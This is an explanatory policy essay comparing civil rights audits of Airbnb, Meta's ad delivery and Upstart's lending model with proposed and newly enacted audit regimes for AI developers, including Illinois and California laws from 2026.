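Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that the reviewer received only aggregated data on real ads, ran no test ads and had no information about costs. They ran their own test as ordinary advertisers, buying each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once without that label. Because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, they used ads for other things, such as hair products, golf and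 college courses. They bought 36 pairs of ads, and each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget.

The system reduced racial variance from above 10 points in all 18 comparisons to below 10 in all of them and below five in 15. Gender variance was mostly small even without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of ads with the system on, which partly assumes that the system works. The raw audience figures don't depend on this estimate. A hair-product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system and about 43% or 44% Black with it.

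The system improved the mix of people who saw the ads, but on average the ads reached 9.8% fewer people with it on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. The settlement allowed this because its metric covered only the mix of people who saw an ad. The metric also counted showings instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly balanced. When the researchers split an ad's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

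Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, as Austin noted in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). It worked much less well there. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, close to the result without the system. They tested only one ad, three times in each category. But the contrast matters because Meta used the same system in all three areas and had to meet a target only in housing.

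### What the audits changed and what lasted

The advertising reforms can't be credited to the audit alone. Meta's list of 117 items includes the terms of the March 2019 settlement, and even the settlement of a lawsuit by content moderators over their working conditions. The auditors had pressed for changes to advertising, but so had journalists, civil rights lawyers and HUD, all within about three years. The new delivery system came from the Justice Department's case, and Austin said Meta had spent more than a year developing it with the department.

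Nobody can observe what either company would have done without an audit. Facebook's audit is more likely to have led to the civil rights team, which Meta said it created as a result, and to some of the detailed voting rules, which the auditors and Facebook staff worked out together. At Airbnb, the Harvard experiment and the public complaints explain why the company acted when it did, and Murphy's review then produced a list of specific changes.

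Some of the voluntary changes did not last. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. It relaxed its hate speech rules to allow some statements about immigrants and about gay and transgender people that it had previously removed, and it closed its main diversity programs. One of these was the Diverse Slate Approach, under which Meta expected managers to consider candidates from underrepresented groups for open jobs. Meta had marked it as implemented in 2021. Another was its supplier diversity program, which had covered commitments from the audit to spend at least $1 billion a year with diverse suppliers, including $100 million with Black-owned ones.

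Meta could drop those commitments on its own, but not the housing ad system. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that the settlement put that system under court oversight until June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta's obligation under it to run the system and pay for a reviewer ended that day.

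## Civil rights audits as a model for auditing AI developers

The clearest call to build on the Airbnb and Facebook audits concerns large technology companies in general. The main proposals for auditing AI developers are modeled chiefly on practices in finance and product safety. These proposals share several features with civil rights audits, but this isn't evidence that anyone copied those audits.

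### Who cites the audits

Baik and Sridharan cite both audits, mainly to show what a voluntary audit can't do. They concluded from their interviews that such an audit depends on how committed the company's leaders are. Advocates told them that Facebook had used "listening" to defuse criticism while avoiding most substantive change. In late 2018, during the audit, it emerged that Facebook was paying a public relations firm to dig for damaging information on civil rights groups, including Color Of Change.

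They therefore proposed a law requiring large technology companies to undergo regular independent civil rights audits, much as the law requires financial audits. It would let the public see how companies make decisions that affect civil rights, and it would hold every company to the same standard. When they wrote in January 2022, Google, Apple, Amazon and Twitter had not agreed to an audit, though Google published one in 2023. They interviewed only Murphy and the advocates, so Facebook's managers might dispute parts of this account. The article doesn't discuss AI developers as a group, although Google and Meta both develop AI.

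In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for lessons for AI in 13 existing audit systems, covering subjects from company accounts to nursing homes and children's toys. They mentioned federal agencies' tests for discrimination and a 2018 human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned of its role in Myanmar, but not the civil rights audits of Airbnb or Facebook.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, draws on a survey of 152 people in and around AI auditing. As background, it cites precedents in securities law and in audit studies like the Harvard one. Two of its recommendations, involving the people most likely to be harmed and disclosing the main findings, match what the Facebook auditors did. But it calls a hired contractor a "second-party" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company.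 By that definition, neither Murphy's Airbnb review nor the Facebook audit was a third-party audit.

The most detailed plan for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify these companies' safety and security claims. Its summary draws comparisons with financial statements, consumer products and food supply chains, and lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The list doesn't mention discrimination, though a discriminatory model could perhaps count as unintended behavior.

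The AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024, would cover algorithms that affect "consequential actions". IAPP's *A view from DC* counts at least six types of mandatory assessment in the draft, many of them third-party audits that companies would have to send to the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has published civil rights standards for AI in hiring. It argues that civil rights statutes already provide basic rules for AI but may need changes because legislators wrote them without AI in mind.

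### The Upstart monitorship

Relman Colfax has also examined an AI company's model directly. Upstart is an online lender whose machine-learning model helps banks decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the offers Upstart made to hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University.

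That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that Relman Colfax would act as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. Upstart gave the firm loan application data and information about its model, so the firm could measure the model's results. The Facebook auditors' chapter on algorithms has no such measurements.

The monitor first compared approval rates and interest rates across groups. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for personal loans about their race, so the monitor had to estimate it from names and addresses. It also checked whether any of the model's inputs was a close stand-in for a protected trait. Finally, it looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that would predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Such an alternative can defeat a lender's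 defense to a disparate-impact claim.

The second report found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants, but found no comparable gap in interest rates. The monitor then identified alternative models that appeared to narrow the approval gap with little loss of accuracy. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

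Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the current model can pick the safer of two borrowers, one who repaid and one who defaulted, 80.0% of the time. It approves Black applicants at 75% of the white rate. An alternative model picks correctly 79.8% of the time and raises the approval ratio to 85%. If each accuracy figure is uncertain by 0.3 percentage points, the 0.2-point gap is too small to establish that the alternative is really worse. The monitor favored treating models within such a margin as equivalent. Upstart objected that even a small drop in accuracy could hurt its business. According to the final report, the two sides reached an impasse, and the monitor had no power to impose its answer.

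So even a monitor with good data and an established legal test could not settle the matter, but it narrowed a general complaint about bias to a specific disagreement over accuracy that a court or regulator could decide.

### Comparing the parts

Civil rights law defines the wrong an auditor is looking for. Raji and colleagues recommend using existing law this way, because an auditor who asks whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act will get further than one who asks, "Is there bias?" Even this standard can shift. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, though it could not repeal the statutes.

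For frontier developers, the closest equivalent is often the company's own safety plan. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Illinois has required the largest developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its plan, much as the Facebook auditors compared the company's conduct with its own policies. Such an audit is easier to pass if the plan promises little.

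Murphy could also turn to established organizations that knew how discrimination affected their members. Their complaints set the agenda for the Facebook audit. Almost anyone could be a victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack or the release of a dangerous pathogen, so no single set of groups can speak for everyone at risk. A frontier auditor would need technical specialists to identify such dangers, but specialists may overlook harms they don't experience themselves.

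Limited access to company information is a problem for both civil rights auditors and AI auditors. Raji and colleagues call lack of access the "most significant vulnerability" in AI auditing, and found that all 13 systems they compared gave auditors some access to confidential information. They cite a study of factory inspections by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The inspectors missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. Facebook's civil rights auditors likewise relied on company staff and never saw the company's internal research on hate speech.

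Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to a model's internals, its training process, governance records and staff. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few auditors would read it under a nondisclosure agreement. The plan also ranks audits by how much confidence they justify, using four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is the best of current practice, and level 2, the near-term goal for leading companies, relies less on what a company says about itself. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so an audit at the recommended levels could still miss research that a company chose to hide.

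An audit's findings also go out of date. Facebook's auditors issued three reports in 26 months, and Upstart's monitor issued four in about three years. Brundage and colleagues note that a change to an AI system can make a conclusion misleading within days. They want automated monitoring between full audits, new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Civil rights auditors could use the same approach, since retraining a lending model may widen a gap that an earlier version had narrowed.

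Frontier audits are harder to publish than civil rights audits because a detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Findings such as loan approval rates by race carry little of that risk. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let companies publish a summary or redacted report while their boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the full version. The public would have to trust that the redactions protected security and not the company's reputation.

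The housing-ad settlement with Meta could force the company to change because a court could enforce its numerical targets, a power that neither the civil rights auditors nor Upstart's monitor had. Civil rights audits and AI audits can both use court-enforced targets, provided someone can specify what the targets should be.

### Why discrimination is easier to measure

Lenders and landlords make the same kind of decision many times, and each decision has a recorded result, so an auditor can compare groups and estimate how likely it is that a gap arose by chance. The Harvard experiment on Airbnb found acceptance rates of 50% and 42%. A researcher would need roughly 600 inquiries per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual standard of statistical significance, and the Harvard team sent far more.

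A catastrophe may never have happened before, and even one would be too many. Suppose an auditor asks a model for dangerous help 1,000 times and it refuses every time. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. The rule also assumes that the auditor's requests resemble real ones, but an attacker would look for wording that gets the model to comply.

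Even a perfect count of failures wouldn't give the probability of disaster, which also depends on what the attacker does next and who might intervene. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. An auditor can much more easily check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who can copy the model, and whether managers overrode a warning from safety staff.

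General-purpose models also make discrimination harder to audit. An employer may use a chatbot to rank job applicants without telling the developer, and only the employer knows who got the job. An auditor could use the Harvard method by submitting identical résumés under different names. This would show whether the model's rankings depend on the name, but not how employers use the rankings. Measuring the effect on applicants would also require data from employers.

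### False assurance and entrenchment

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), published by the German Marshall Fund, a policy organization. If nobody has settled who should conduct an audit, what it should cover and by what standard, a company can use a weak audit to make a harmful system look safe. Raji and colleagues describe such a case. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned a review that covered the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. The company controlled the release of the results and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the report.

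Facebook's audit only partly fits this pattern. Facebook could point to it as proof of good intentions, but the published report condemned some of the company's most important decisions. Stating the level of assurance, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would help readers tell a review of documents from a test of the product, but it wouldn't stop a company from advertising only that it had passed an audit.

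The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, raised a broader objection in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), arguing that audits can entrench the industry by making technical evaluation the main response to harm and drawing attention away from stronger measures. An auditor can report that a face recognition system is equally accurate for all races without addressing whether the police should use it at all.

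This objection counts against audits that replace other regulation but is less persuasive against audits that supply evidence for regulators. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations of algorithms with contributing to lawsuits, moratoriums, and the recall or redesign of products. However, many of those investigators had no contract with the company and could choose questions it would rather avoid.

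Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. They recommend that a regulator or accrediting body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool covered by the law unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool will be used.

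The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law doesn't require the auditor to test for bias by age or disability, and it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers initially decide whether their tools do.

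For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had no covered tool. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as a cautionary example, saying its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A legal mandate of the kind Baik and Sridharan want would therefore need to specify which companies it covers and what must happen after a bad result.

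### The laws of 2026

Illinois passed the first state law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

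The law requires regular audits, as Baik and Sridharan wanted for civil rights, but its safety plans concern catastrophic risk. An auditor could find a developer fully compliant without learning whether its model treats Black and white job applicants alike.

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 governs audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. It requires a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing these audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

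AB 1405 forbids auditors to negotiate for or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters. Such a rule would have barred a move like the Airbnb adviser's, who joined the company's staff a month before its audit came out. SB 813 lets the company under review pay the verification organization at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company therefore can't reward the organization directly for a favorable result, but the organization still has a reason to please the company, which could hire it again.

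SB 813 doesn't guarantee civil rights groups a role. The agency must consult "as appropriate" with any of several listed parties, including civil society organizations. Its working groups, however, must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The verification organizations must report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding, but SB 813 doesn't require them to publish their findings about particular models.

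Six days after the signing, CDT warned that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". An early version of SB 813 came close to the second problem because it would have given developers a defense against some lawsuits if an approved organization had certified their model. A later draft reduced this defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

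Other changes favored the industry. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed amendments on August 24 that removed a proposed state AI commission and instructions to develop minimum standards. It still opposed both bills, while OpenAI supported them and called for mandatory national safety requirements.

California addresses civil rights more directly through its purchasing. The state now requires AI vendors seeking its contracts to address bias and civil rights violations, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A developer can avoid that requirement by not selling to the state.
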